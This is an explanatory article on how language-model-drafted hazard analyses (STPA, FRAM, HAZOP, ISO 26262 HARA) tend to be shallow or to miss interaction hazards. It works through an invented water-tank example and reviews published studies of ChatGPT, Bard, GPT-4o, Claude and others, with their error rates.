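# Plausible but shallow hazard lists from language models

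## What is a shallow hazard list?

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for a system's hazards and their causes, so that engineers can control them before anyone gets hurt. Safety standards for cars, railways and civil aircraft prescribe it, but it is slow. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that under one popular method, a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 descriptions of unsafe commands and 320 accident scenarios. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write a first draft in seconds, so engineers have begun to ask them for one.

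An entry in a hazard list is shallow if it would be equally true of many other systems and uses no fact about the one being analyzed. A list is shallow if most of its entries are shallow. A list drafted by a language model can be fluent and tidy and still be shallow.

### Losses, hazards and causes

A loss is a harm that people want to prevent, such as an injury, a death or a destroyed asset. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when the conditions around it are bad. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on where the nearest city is. The plant's engineers can't control the wind and may have no say over the city's location, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A cause is an event, condition or decision that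 brings a hazard about, such as a cracked pipe or a skipped inspection.

People often confuse hazards with their causes. Leveson and Thomas list "brake failure", "engine failure" and "operator is distracted" among the things that analysts wrongly write down as hazards. They say a hazard should name the system, an unsafe condition and the losses that can follow, as in "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight". The distinction matters because someone who starts from "brake failure" will look for broken brakes, but a car can fail to stop in time even when its brakes work. In everyday use, though, a "hazard list" includes both hazards and causes.

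Many lists also include a severity rating, a grade for how bad the harm would be. Engineers often combine it with grades for how likely the harm is and how easily someone could avoid it.

### The main methods

Engineers have several established ways of searching, which direct their attention to different things.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each component can fail and writes down the consequences. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is common in the process industry, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" or "no" to each section of a plant to identify deviations such as "no flow" or "more pressure", then asks what could cause each deviation and where it would lead.

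System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses and hazards. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then asks whether it could be dangerous to give each command, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst explains how each of these unsafe cases could come about. In the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), the analyst instead studies how ordinary variation in linked activities can combine into something dangerous. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies both methods to the deployment of advanced AI inside the companies that develop it.

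Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the car industry's procedure under the safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers place a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate the result for severity, exposure (how often the situation comes up) and controllability (whether the driver or anyone else could still avoid the harm). A fixed table converts the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), or into QM, which means that no special safety level applies. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,000 real HARA cases, includes one in which a car is slowing at 40 km/h towards a junction while a vulnerable road user crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers gave it the top severity and exposure grades but judged the situation easy to control, which yields ASIL B. If they had judged it hard to control, the result would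 have been ASIL D. Engineers must find hazards before they can rate them, and a note in the standard, which Raeisdanaei and colleagues quote, names FMEA and HAZOP as suitable methods.

The choice of method affects what turns up. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a comparison at a fertilizer plant, where separate expert teams applied HAZOP and STPA to the same carbon dioxide removal system, using only information from before the system went into operation. The HAZOP team came up with 436 actions. None of them covered the need to cut off a seal gas supply when another unit, the methanator, tripped, and that gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team had less than half the people and less than half the time, and its results did anticipate the causes of the incident. Leveson is the leading developer of STPA and this is a single plant, so I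 wouldn't

 rank the methods on it. It does show that 436 careful actions from qualified people can leave out a gap in how one piece of equipment should respond to another.

### A water tank

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) tried out ChatGPT on a water heater. The following example is invented, but it borrows its parts from that water heater.

A tank holds 100 litres of water. A controller switches on a 3 kW heater whenever a thermometer reads below the setpoint of 60 °C. The thermometer is in the outlet pipe, some way from the tank. The user opens and shuts a valve at the end of that pipe, and cold water flows into the tank only as hot water flows out. The loss is a scald, and the hazard is water flowing out at more than 90 °C.

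A shallow list of causes might run:

- thermometer failure
- heater malfunction
- software error
- power loss
- operator error

Most of this is reasonable. A thermometer that reads too low would keep the heater on, and so would a heater switch that sticks. Power loss is the exception, because on this description a power cut would turn the heater off and make the water colder.

Now suppose that the tank is at 60 °C and the user shuts the valve. The water standing in the outlet pipe starts to cool. The thermometer correctly reads 50 °C, then 40 °C, and the controller switches the heater on and leaves it on. No cold water enters, because none is leaving. Ignoring heat losses, the time from 60 to 90 °C is

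100 kg × 4,186 J/kg·K × 30 K ÷ 3,000 W = 4,186 seconds,

or about 70 minutes. A real tank would take somewhat longer; with a steady loss of 300 W the figure would be about 78 minutes. Nothing in the design stops the heating at 90 °C either, and another 23 minutes or so would bring the water to the boil. When the user opens the valve again, the first water out is the cool water from the pipe, which feels harmless. Then comes the water from the tank. The thermometer now reads hot and the controller cuts the heater, by which time there are 100 litres of scalding water behind the valve.

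No part has failed. The thermometer accurately measured the water around it, the controller followed its rule, the heater heated, and the user shut a tap. This is an interaction hazard, which arises from how parts, people and surroundings affect each other and can occur even when no part is broken. Leveson and Thomas call this kind of reading "correct but misleading information". Their example is an aircraft's wheel sensor that reports zero speed because the wheels have locked, while the aircraft is still moving.

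An FMEA that stopped at failures of single components would not list this hazard. A HAZOP team that applied "no flow" to the outlet pipe would have a fair chance of finding it. In STPA, the analyst would ask when the command "heater on" is dangerous. One answer is "when the tank is already at 60 °C and the outlet is shut". The analyst would then ask why the controller would give the command in that state, and the reason is the position of the thermometer.

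Neither "software error" nor "thermometer failure" would have helped anyone find this problem before an accident, though both loosely cover it and an investigator could probably file it under either afterward. "Thermometer failure" also suggests the wrong repair, which is to add a second thermometer. In the same pipe, it would give the same reading as the first. Moving the thermometer into the tank would remove this route to the hazard.

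Real accidents have the same form. Leveson describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. A protection system closed the gas discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. The system worked as its designers intended, but closing the line also trapped gas from an unforeseen reaction, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst.

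### The substitution test

A quick way to spot a shallow entry is to replace the system's name with another's and check whether the entry is still true. "Thermometer failure could cause the water heater to overheat" is just as true of an oven, an incubator or a greenhouse, and "operator error" applies to nearly any system with an operator.

An entry about thermometer failure is false of a bicycle, but that doesn't make it specific. A similar system gives a much better test, ideally one with the same parts in a different arrangement. One such substitute is the same tank with the thermometer moved inside it. The thermometer can still fail, so the shallow entry still applies word for word. The entry about the closed outlet becomes false, because the controller now gets the temperature of the tank itself.

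Wu and colleagues print a pair of entries that shows the difference in practice. In the scenario a car at 40 km/h follows another at 20 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind. The expert entry has the car unexpectedly generating drive force on a downhill urban road and hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. One of the language models they tested wrote that the car "unexpectedly accelerates on a straight urban road and rear-ends the vehicle ahead". That sentence would serve for a gap of five metres or of a hundred, although the gap affects how much time the driver has to react. (The slope is weaker evidence, since the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it doesn't mention one.)

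Leveson and Thomas similarly insist that every unsafe command include its context. They accept "provides Brake command during normal takeoff" but reject "provides Brake command resulting in a collision", which gives the outcome but not the circumstances. They say the most common mistake in the last step of STPA is to list single factors, such as a failed wheel speed sensor or a loss of power, without a scenario to connect them. They were writing in 2018 for human analysts, who were making shallow lists before chatbots did.

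The test has limits, because a generic entry can be true and necessary. Thermometers do fail, and an analysis of the tank would be worse if it left this out. Generality is an advantage when stating hazards, as opposed to causes. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" applies to every airliner, and Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than seven to ten hazards in about that style. The test is most useful for causes and scenarios.

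A specific entry can also be false. "With the outlet shut, the 3 kW heater takes the tank from 60 to 90 °C in seven minutes" uses several facts about the tank, but the time is wrong by a factor of ten. An entry can also mention facts without using them. "Failure of the thermometer in the outlet pipe of the 100-litre tank" looks specific, but nothing in it depends on where the thermometer is or how much the tank holds. A reader can test for this by changing a fact and checking whether the entry would have to change too.

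### Four faults, and three kinds of complaint

Shallow lists tend to have other things wrong with them, which fall roughly into four groups.

Missed interactions are the closed outlet and its relatives: the list covers the parts and leaves out what happens between them.

A cause does not belong in the list if it is invented, and it is misplaced if it appears under the wrong hazard. A "stuck pressure relief valve" would be invented here, because the description of the tank includes no such valve. Power loss is a real cause, but it belongs under a different hazard, such as water too cold to kill bacteria.

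Repetition means listing the same hazard and cause more than once in different words. For example, "thermometer failure" under hardware, "faulty temperature sensor" under instrumentation and "incorrect reading due to sensor malfunction" under control are three rows that describe the same problem.

Overconfident ratings are grades given without evidence. For example, "Thermometer failure: severity high, likelihood low" is unsupported when the description doesn't include the thermometer's make, its failure record or any indication of who uses the tap, even though the rating looks like a finding.

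*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) raises much the same concerns. It applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools themselves and sets out 29 principles for them. These include considering interactions as well as single failures, inventing no standards or technical terms, and giving a confidence level and reasons for each finding. Another principle covers near-duplicates, but only those that appear when a tool merges the output of several models. The paper does not use the four-part division, and its principles reflect what the researchers thought worth guarding against, not how often each fault occurs.

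People tend to confuse three different complaints about a hazard list: that it is shallow, false or incomplete. Diemert and Weber separated the first two when they sorted ChatGPT's words into "correct and useful", "correct but not useful" and "incorrect". "Operator error" is correct but not useful. A reviewer can strike it out or ask for more detail, which mostly just takes time. The seven-minute heating claim is incorrect, and a reviewer needs to know some physics, or at least do the calculation, to catch it.

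Incompleteness is a property of the list as a whole. Ten entries can each be true, specific and useful while the list omits an eleventh hazard that scalds somebody, and checking the ten won't reveal the omission. To find it, someone has to compare the list with an accident that has since happened or with a reference analysis, which is an analysis of the same system by experts. References can also have gaps. The 436 actions from the fertilizer plant would have seemed an excellent reference before the hydrogen fire showed that they were incomplete.

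## Do the lists miss hazards that arise between parts?

Judging by a handful of published exercises, the lists often miss hazards that arise between parts, although the evidence is mostly experts criticizing single outputs and includes few counts. Part of the problem is that these hazards are harder to list than component failures, for people as well as language models, because there are many more places to look.

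### Counting the combinations

Take a system of eight parts. Someone listing component failures has eight things to think about. Someone looking for interactions has to consider at least the pairs, and eight parts form

8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs.

If each of eight parts can be in three states (say working, stuck on and stuck off), a part-by-part list has at most 8 × 3 = 24 entries. The eight parts form 28 pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of states, or 252 in all. They also form 56 groups of three, each with 27 combinations, or 1,512 in all. With 16 parts, the part-by-part list grows to at most 48 entries, while the pairs have 1,080 combinations.

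These figures leave out timing and people. In the water tank described earlier, "outlet shut, heater on" counts as one combination, but it is harmless for ten minutes and dangerous after seventy. Three states also can't describe the user, who can shut the tap and forget about it.

Most of the 252 combinations are harmless and some can't occur, so the figure measures the work of searching and is a poor guide to the number of hazards. Nobody writes out all 252, and STPA shortens the search by starting from commands. The tank's controller has two, "heater on" and "heater off", and the analyst asks four questions about each, eight in all. But the questions are open-ended. To say when switching the heater on would be dangerous, the analyst still has to think of the shut valve, the cooling pipe and the missing inflow together. Thinking of a component failure takes much less effort, since "thermometer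 failure" more or less follows from the word "thermometer".

Research on AI agents, a neighbouring field, offers a measurement of what people miss when they check hazards one at a time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents built on 16 models in environments with one hazard, such as a faulty app or a planted instruction, and in environments with several at once. Of the failures flagged in the combined environments, 18.9% occurred in none of the matching single-hazard runs. The figure is only a rough guide, because "hazard" here means an awkward condition placed in the agent's way, and a rare failure could be absent from the single-hazard runs by luck. About four-fifths of the failures also occurred in single-hazard runs, so checking hazards one at a time is worthwhile but incomplete.

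### What two chatbots left out

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out risk assessments on their own, using STPA and FRAM. Both methods are designed to reveal interactions, so a model that followed them properly ought to find some. The abstract reports that both chatbots "failed to use systems thinking" and did not follow up on the outputs of earlier prompts. ChatGPT's responses were generally more comprehensive and kept closer to the requested format.

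The loose phrase "systems thinking" has a fairly definite meaning in STPA. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the analyst has to consider that the controller's picture of the process may be wrong or incomplete, that a correct command may never take effect, and that the process may not respond as expected.

Each step uses the results of the one before, so a model that ignores its earlier output can lose an interaction it has already found. Suppose that a model analyzing the water tank notes at one step that "heater on" is dangerous while the outlet is shut. At the next step it gives the causes as sensor failure, a software bug and loss of power. Each answer looks acceptable separately, but the shut outlet has dropped out. (This example is invented. The abstract gives the verdict without entries.)

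An earlier study that shares an author, *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, 2025), is more useful for seeing real entries because it includes the prompts and much of the chatbots' output. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and Google Bard, since renamed Gemini, and submitted the paper in February 2024, so it is outdated as a guide to what models can do. It is still the most detailed account here of how a chatbot misses an interaction.

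FRAM represents each activity, or "function", as a hexagon with six aspects: input, output, control, resource, precondition and timing. A link connects the output of one function to one of the other five aspects of another function, as when a completed request form becomes the input to triage.

The researchers asked Bard for the main functions in an emergency CT scan at a large English hospital, from the request in the emergency department to the report. Bard listed eight: requesting the scan, triaging the request, scheduling, preparing the patient, performing the scan, analyzing the images, reporting and documenting. Each is reasonable, but the list left out moving the patient from the emergency department, where they are during scheduling, to radiology, where they are prepared for the scan. When the researchers pointed this out, Bard added three functions: requesting a transfer, assigning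 a porter and transporting the patient.

The gap matters because much of what can go wrong in radiology depends on what happened before the patient arrived. Sujan and colleagues note that preparation varies with whether the patient is conscious, whether they come in a bed or on foot, and whether the emergency staff have already placed a cannula and removed anything metal. One department's work affects another's in these ways, and an analysis that omits the transfer has no obvious place to record the effects.

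The links between functions had gaps as well. Bard filled in the six aspects for each function, and when the researchers loaded the result into FRAM's drawing software, they found many "orphans", which are aspects that appear in only one function and so connect to nothing. They then told Bard that every aspect had to be the output of some other function and that no orphans should remain. Bard added background functions but left a considerable number of orphans, and suggested that the diagram might benefit from further refinement. The researchers think that more prompting could have removed the rest. Missing links matter because analysts use FRAM to trace how variation in one function spreads to the next.

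Next, the researchers asked how each function's output might vary and how that variation might spread. For triage, Bard wrote that misjudgements could lead to inappropriate prioritization. For preparation, it wrote that patients might not comply with guidelines on fasting. Sujan and colleagues found such entries meaningful but thought they focused on error, misunderstanding and non-compliance, whereas analysts often use FRAM to identify the trade-offs staff have to make. They give the example of a radiologist who has to both triage new referrals and report on finished scans. A radiologist working on a complex case may prefer to finish it without interruption, leaving new referrals to wait.

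Nobody in that example has made a mistake. The uninterrupted report is probably better for the patient it concerns, but any harm falls on another patient, whose referral nobody has opened yet. "Misjudged urgency" doesn't describe this, because nobody has judged the urgency. Bard's recommendation to review the triage criteria wouldn't help either, because the referral sits unread while the only person who could read it is busy.

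### A runway with one aircraft

Sujan and colleagues' other case was runway incursions, which they studied after an airliner and a coast guard aircraft collided at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024. They asked GPT-3.5 to analyze ground movements at a major airport. It produced 14 functions in sequence, from landing clearance to the checks before take-off. When asked for known hazards, it listed four: communication failures, failed safety checks, deviation from taxiing protocol, and problems with boarding procedures. It gave the variation behind the failed safety checks as "human error, equipment malfunction".

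None of the four rows includes two aircraft on the same runway, the accident that prompted the exercise. In the functions, the aircraft also taxis to the runway after it receives take-off clearance. Real controllers give permission to taxi and to take off separately, and the wait between them helps keep a departing aircraft off an occupied runway. So the analysis lacks a link at about the point where an incursion would begin.

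Sujan and colleagues give a more favourable assessment. They found both the diagram and the hazard list useful for understanding the Haneda accident, and they credit GPT-3.5 with drawing attention to communication links and confusion on taxiways. But they say its proposed remedies, such as more training and better signs, all belong to traditional safety thinking.

The study is limited because the researchers ran one tool on each case, chose their prompts by intuition and did not set out to compare the chatbots with human analysts. They report only the gaps they happened to notice. They knew the CT pathway and could spot the missing transfer, but they had little experience of air traffic control. They warn that gaps may go undetected when the analyst lacks knowledge of the system. Two of the three researchers also have an interest in FRAM. Sujan's company sells training in it, and Slater works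 with a non-profit group that supports its users. Sujan is also an author of the Kaya study, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

### Operators who do two things at once

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, made a related mistake in a study with different reviewers. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) used it to assess how operators might fail during a steam generator tube rupture at a nuclear plant. In this accident, a broken tube lets radioactive water from the reactor's cooling circuit leak into the steam circuit. Claude first wrote the accident scenarios without any plant documents, then analyzed them with a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

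Claude listed six ways in which the operators could fail, including failing to cool the reactor's water and failing to lower its pressure. The experts said that analysts commonly treat these two as one event "because they are iterative actions and one affects the other". Operators lower the pressure to stop the leak, but hot water boils if the pressure falls too far, so how far they can safely lower it depends on how much they have cooled the water. Claude's table put the two tasks in separate rows, even though it gave the operators from minute 15 to minute 45 for cooling and from minute 25 to minute 50 for lowering the pressure, an overlap of 20 minutes.

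The experts objected that these entries were too fine-grained for the method, not that they were incorrect. They also found that Claude had skipped the operational narrative, timeline and task analysis that should come first. An analyst would be likely to notice simultaneous actions during those steps. Hildebrandt and Arigi do credit the model with understanding how plant systems, procedures and operator responses relate, but in this single analysis, that understanding evidently didn't ensure that those relationships shaped the list.

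### Why a hazard might be absent

When a list omits an interaction hazard, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

- *Missing fact.* The prompt did not contain the design detail on which the hazard depends. If nobody says that the tank's thermometer is in the outlet pipe, no analyst can find the closed-outlet hazard except by asking. The remedy is a better description.
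- *Unused fact.* The detail was available and the model did not apply it. More description won't help much here.
- *Unasked question.* No step in the method or the prompt led towards the hazard. An FMEA limited to single component failures is one example. The remedy is a different method or a more pointed question.

The first prompt didn't mention the patient transfer that Bard missed, although the researchers' description of the pathway in the paper does. But the prompt did say that the request came from the emergency department, and hospitals generally have to move such patients to a scanner. Once the researchers raised the matter, Bard wrote about transport teams, pagers, wheelchairs and checks on the patient's identity. It could produce the general knowledge, but did so only after someone pointed out the gap. Bard would, however, have lacked local facts, such as a hospital having one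 porter on duty at night.

A later prompt in the same study gives better evidence. The researchers told Bard to act as an experienced radiographer and criticize its own analysis. The prompt added no facts about the hospital's layout or staffing. Bard's answer nevertheless included the shortage of radiographers, a statement that scheduling is less linear than the diagram suggested, and a description of triage as a complex activity in which staff balance several factors. The triage description is close to the trade-off Bard had left out, so a missing fact can't explain that omission. However, the new prompt also asked a different question, and with only one run, we can't tell whether asking the original question again would have worked as well.

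In two other cases the detail was available. Claude's own scenario analysis included the overlapping time windows, and the scenario that Wu and colleagues print included the 33-metre gap that a model dropped from the rear-end collision described earlier. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference when they varied the complexity of the input to an early ChatGPT. This gives a little more reason to doubt that longer descriptions would solve the problem, although a more complex description needn't contain the one detail that matters.

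It is harder to separate an unused fact from an unasked question. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, shows why. The benchmark gave five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sets of sensor readings along with the safety limit for each sensor. In 20 of its 60 scenarios several readings were high together, but none exceeded its own limit. Occupational hygienists assess some mixtures by dividing each concentration by its limit and adding up the results, with a total above 1 as a cause for concern. In one example, the readings for carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine particles and organic vapours give

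56/70 + 1,640/2,000 + 44/55 + 810/1,000 = 3.23.

The models went through the sensors one at a time, found each within its safe range and concluded that the environment was safe.

Iqbal's headline contrast is between near-perfect scores on single sensors and near-zero scores on combinations, but the two sets of scores answer different questions. The single-sensor scores are for noticing that a number exceeds a limit, and the combination scores are for judging the danger and recommending action. A fairer comparison uses the recommended actions in both cases:

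| Model | One sensor over its limit | Several sensors high together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.769 | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek | 0.764 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4o | 0.283 | 0.000 |
| Kimi | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.076 | 0.017 |

Gemini's score falls steeply and DeepSeek's much less. The other three did badly even with one sensor, so their scores reveal little about how they handle combinations. All five models scored low in both kinds of scenario on whether precautions were needed, partly because the marking was strict. The answer key is also open to argument, since the adding-up rule is meant for substances with similar effects on the body, and carbon monoxide and fine particles may not qualify. Iqbal recommends that a certified hygienist check the key.

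The prompt included every reading and every limit, but Iqbal left testing prompts that explicitly asked for a joint assessment to future work. The models may have been unable to combine the readings, or they may only have needed an explicit instruction to do so.

The runway case has the same ambiguity. The prompt asked for one sequence, from a plane landing to a later flight taking off, and a list built on one sequence has no natural place for an encounter between two aircraft. Sujan and colleagues think that asking for "known issues and hazards" nudged GPT-3.5 towards a traditional analysis. They got richer results from the CT prompts, but with a different chatbot and a different system, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt. Even when the analyst in *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) explicitly asked for hazards of a whole satellite, ChatGPT offered the failure of one component,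 the onboard processing unit.

Tetteh and colleagues' software creates a slot for each combination of controller, command and STPA's four types of unsafe command. The language model must fill each slot with a concrete case or a reason why none applies. The tank's heater controller would get eight slots, so the model would have to consider when "heater on" is dangerous. It could still answer with only a component failure, such as "when the thermometer has failed". The model also names the controllers, in an earlier step without slots. If it leaves out the user who opens and shuts the valve, the software creates no slots for the user's commands. The researchers score coverage against the tool's own principles, so their figures don't measure how many real interaction hazards the slots help the model find.

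None of these studies includes an experiment that separates all three explanations, though one would be simple enough. Researchers would take a hazard that experts had already confirmed and give one model the same system with and without the crucial design detail. They would ask a general question in some runs and a pointed one in others ("what happens if the outlet stays shut for an hour?"), with enough repetitions to average out chance.

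The search also turned up no 2026 study that counts missed interaction hazards against a reference analysis, even though language models now draft analyses in which those hazards could be counted. *How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM's to Generate Initial System Models* (Slater, 2025) describes a workflow that turns a written account of a process into a linked FRAM diagram. *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems* (2026) uses a specialized model to generate the FRAM analysis and checks the method against recent accidents, which can reveal a missed interaction only if it has already caused an accident. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) includes a HAZOP that AI agents made for an ammonia plant, covering 16 plant sections, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios. No human HAZOP team has reviewed it, so nobody knows how many scenarios are missing.

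## How often are the causes invented or attached to the wrong hazard?

A knowledgeable reader can spot a false cause because it appears in the list, whereas an omission leaves nothing to check. Published figures for wrong entries range from 0% to more than 60%. Much of that range comes from differences in what each research team counted, so the studies are better evidence of which errors occur than of how often they occur.

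### Five kinds of causal error

A cause can be wrong in at least five ways, and a reviewer needs different knowledge to catch each.

- *The system lacks the component or function.* Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had models analyze software that plans radiotherapy from CT scans. One entry that the experts threw out concerned MRI scans, which the software doesn't support. Anyone who knows the design can spot this.
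- *The physics is wrong, or the effect runs in the wrong direction.* ChatGPT wrote, in Diemert and Weber's water-heater study, that the valve letting water into the tank has no effect on the temperature of the water leaving it. Catching this takes some physics.
- *A real cause is tied to the wrong hazard.* In the study by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, GPT-4o linked a failure to engage an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes to the hazard of flying too close to other aircraft. The failure is real, but wheel brakes work on the ground, so it belongs with leaving the runway.
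- *A component failure stands in for a system hazard.* The satellite analysis mentioned earlier, in which ChatGPT offered the failure of the onboard processing unit, is an example. The unit can fail. But the entry never names the dangerous state of the satellite, so nobody goes on to ask what else could bring that state about.
- *The incident, standard clause or source is made up.* An entry might cite clause 14.3 of a standard that ends at clause 10. (This example is invented.) The reviewer has to look up the source.

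### Half-true answers about a water heater

Diemert and Weber made the most detailed count of false statements, but it is also one of the oldest. They used the version of ChatGPT from 9 January 2023, which they describe as running GPT-3, so their percentages are out of date. Their method is still worth following because few later studies looked as closely at what was wrong in each answer.

They described three versions of a water heater. The simplest had a controller, a heater, a tank and a thermometer. The others added valves on the flow in and out, and a second feedback loop within the physical equipment, such as a heat exchanger. For each version they named every element, stated every relationship in short template sentences, added some constraints and defined the dangerous event, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90 °C. They also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous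 events, because in early trials without that sentence it had suggested others, such as the water in the tank freezing.

Then they asked 78 yes/no questions, each combining a command with one of STPA's guide phrases. A typical question was whether switching the heater on too early could push the outgoing water above 90 °C. They kept the first answer to each.

The two researchers separately labelled every word of the answers "useful", "not useful" or "incorrect", then met to discuss their labels and could change them. After the discussion their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). Where they still disagreed, words labelled "useful" and "not useful" counted as useful, and words labelled "not useful" and "incorrect" counted as incorrect. They dropped words labelled "useful" by one and "incorrect" by the other.

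| Design | Answers | Words correct and useful | Words correct but not useful | Words incorrect | Answers with something incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 3 of 6 |
| Middle | 28 | 44% | 39% | 17% | 14 of 28 |
| Most complex | 44 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 29 of 44 |

Across all three designs, about 35% of the words were correct and useful, and 50 of the 78 answers contained at least some useful material. Diemert and Weber conclude that ChatGPT's answers got worse as the system became more complex.

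The evidence for the first step of that decline is weak. The paper's statistical test treated each word as a separate observation, although the words in one false sentence are not independent. The 11% for the simplest design comes from only six answers, and half the answers for each of the simplest and middle designs contained an error. The evidence for the second step is stronger, since the average answer went from about 20 incorrect words to about 41. But the most complex design added new commands as well as more parts, and questions about valves may have been harder than questions about heaters.

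One answer, printed in full in the paper, mixes true and false statements in the same tone. Asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the outgoing water exceed 90 °C, ChatGPT correctly answered no. But it explained that the heater and the surrounding air primarily determine the water's temperature, which the reviewers marked incorrect because it ignores the cooling effect of the incoming water. The sentence that ended with this false claim began with a true one, that the inflow valve controls the flow into the tank. Two more sentences, about the water level and what the controller could do if it monitored the level, were true but didn't help answer the question.

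The false reason didn't make this answer wrong, but it would make the next one wrong. If the inflow valve had no effect on temperature, leaving it shut would be safe too, but the lack of cold inflow lets the water tank described earlier overheat. A reviewer who checks only the verdict would mark the answer as correct and might apply the bad reasoning to another row of the table. Diemert and Weber don't report how many of the 78 yes/no verdicts were right, so we can't tell from their data how often a correct verdict came with an unsound reason.

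They also found an explanation, even a false one, more useful than a bare yes or no, because checking it made them think and sometimes led them to insights that weren't in ChatGPT's text. They therefore suspect that their percentages understate the method's value. They add that an apparently wrong answer can expose something missing from the system description. For instance, the invented relief valve in the water-tank example might prompt someone to ask why the tank doesn't have one.

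This is plausible, though it rests on the impressions of two experienced STPA users analyzing a water heater. They could tell that the reasoning was false, and a reviewer who couldn't would not get the same benefit.

The study has other limits, most of which Diemert and Weber acknowledge. They tested one version of one tool, and other reviewers might have coded the answers differently. They deliberately left some constraints out of the descriptions. Yes/no questions also supply the candidate cause, so the model only has to judge it. A model writing its own list also has to come up with the causes, which gives it more room to invent them. All three designs were simple systems with everyday vocabulary, unlike most systems that need a hazard analysis.

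### What experts accept and reject in newer lists

Two years later, Raeisdanaei and colleagues used the same three labels on the output of GPT-4o and got much better results. They gave the model a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system, a set of losses and hazards, and some worked examples, then asked for 50 unsafe commands and 50 loss scenarios, which describe how a hazard could arise. Annotators who knew STPA marked five of the commands (10%) and none of the scenarios incorrect. They marked 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

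The score for scenarios is hard to accept as it stands. The researchers copied their eight hazards from a chapter of the *STPA Handbook* that uses examples from several systems. The set therefore included a satellite that can't collect scientific data and a nuclear plant that releases dangerous materials. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to hazards from other systems, and the annotators marked all 22 correct and useful. One of the 22 was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection."

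Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing, correctly, that STPA allows a scenario to link to a hazard without linking to a particular command. But they prompted the model for scenarios of the system in the diagram, and their own definition of "incorrect" covers entries that don't pertain to the system or its environment. If all 22 counted as incorrect, the error rate would rise from 0% to 44%. That is probably too harsh, since one of the borrowed hazards, a vehicle coming too close to terrain, could apply to an aircraft. The prompt also contributed to the problem by supplying the satellite.

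The prompt for the unsafe commands included the same mixed set of hazards, but the results were better. Each entry had to name a command from the diagram, and all 50 concerned the braking system. None used the nuclear hazard. The worked examples may also have helped, but the contrast suggests that tying each entry to a real part of the system keeps out some irrelevant causes. Entries can still be attached to the wrong hazard, as with the brake failure listed under mid-air separation.

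A second experiment in the same paper tested links between hazards and losses, which come one step after the links between causes and hazards. The researchers gave the model 75 hazard-loss pairs from five systems and asked whether each pair belonged together. The published percentages imply that the model found every link in the handbook and added nine others. For a radiation therapy system, half the links it proposed were not in the handbook.

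But some of those extra links were right. The handbook doesn't connect a non-patient's unnecessary exposure to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues reasonably say that it should. So the nine include gaps in the handbook as well as errors by the model. The handbook is public, so it may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

Nair and colleagues used four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to propose ways the planning process could fail in the Radiation Planning Assistant, a real product developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Their team of medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers agreed to exclude 44 of the 190 proposed failures (23%) as "not meaningful" or "not relevant".

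Those two labels cover more than false causes. "Not meaningful" included entries too vague to act on, such as hesitation to raise concerns, and scenarios that could not happen in this workflow. "Not relevant" entries concerned something outside the workflow, as with the MRI scans. Nair and colleagues don't give separate counts, so the 23% includes both shallow and false entries. They also don't break down the exclusions by model or prompt. It would have been useful to know whether the list from the team member who supplied the user manual and workflow guides had fewer inventions.

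The study also provides the best evidence here that models can propose sound causes that experts had missed. After removing duplicates, the team kept 79 entries, none of which had appeared in either of two earlier expert analyses of the same software. The experts ranked one entry as the greatest risk: a user skips the manual quality checks because they believe the software has already done them. Two groups of clinical users in South Africa agreed that this belief could make users complacent, though they said their own procedures made a skipped check less likely.

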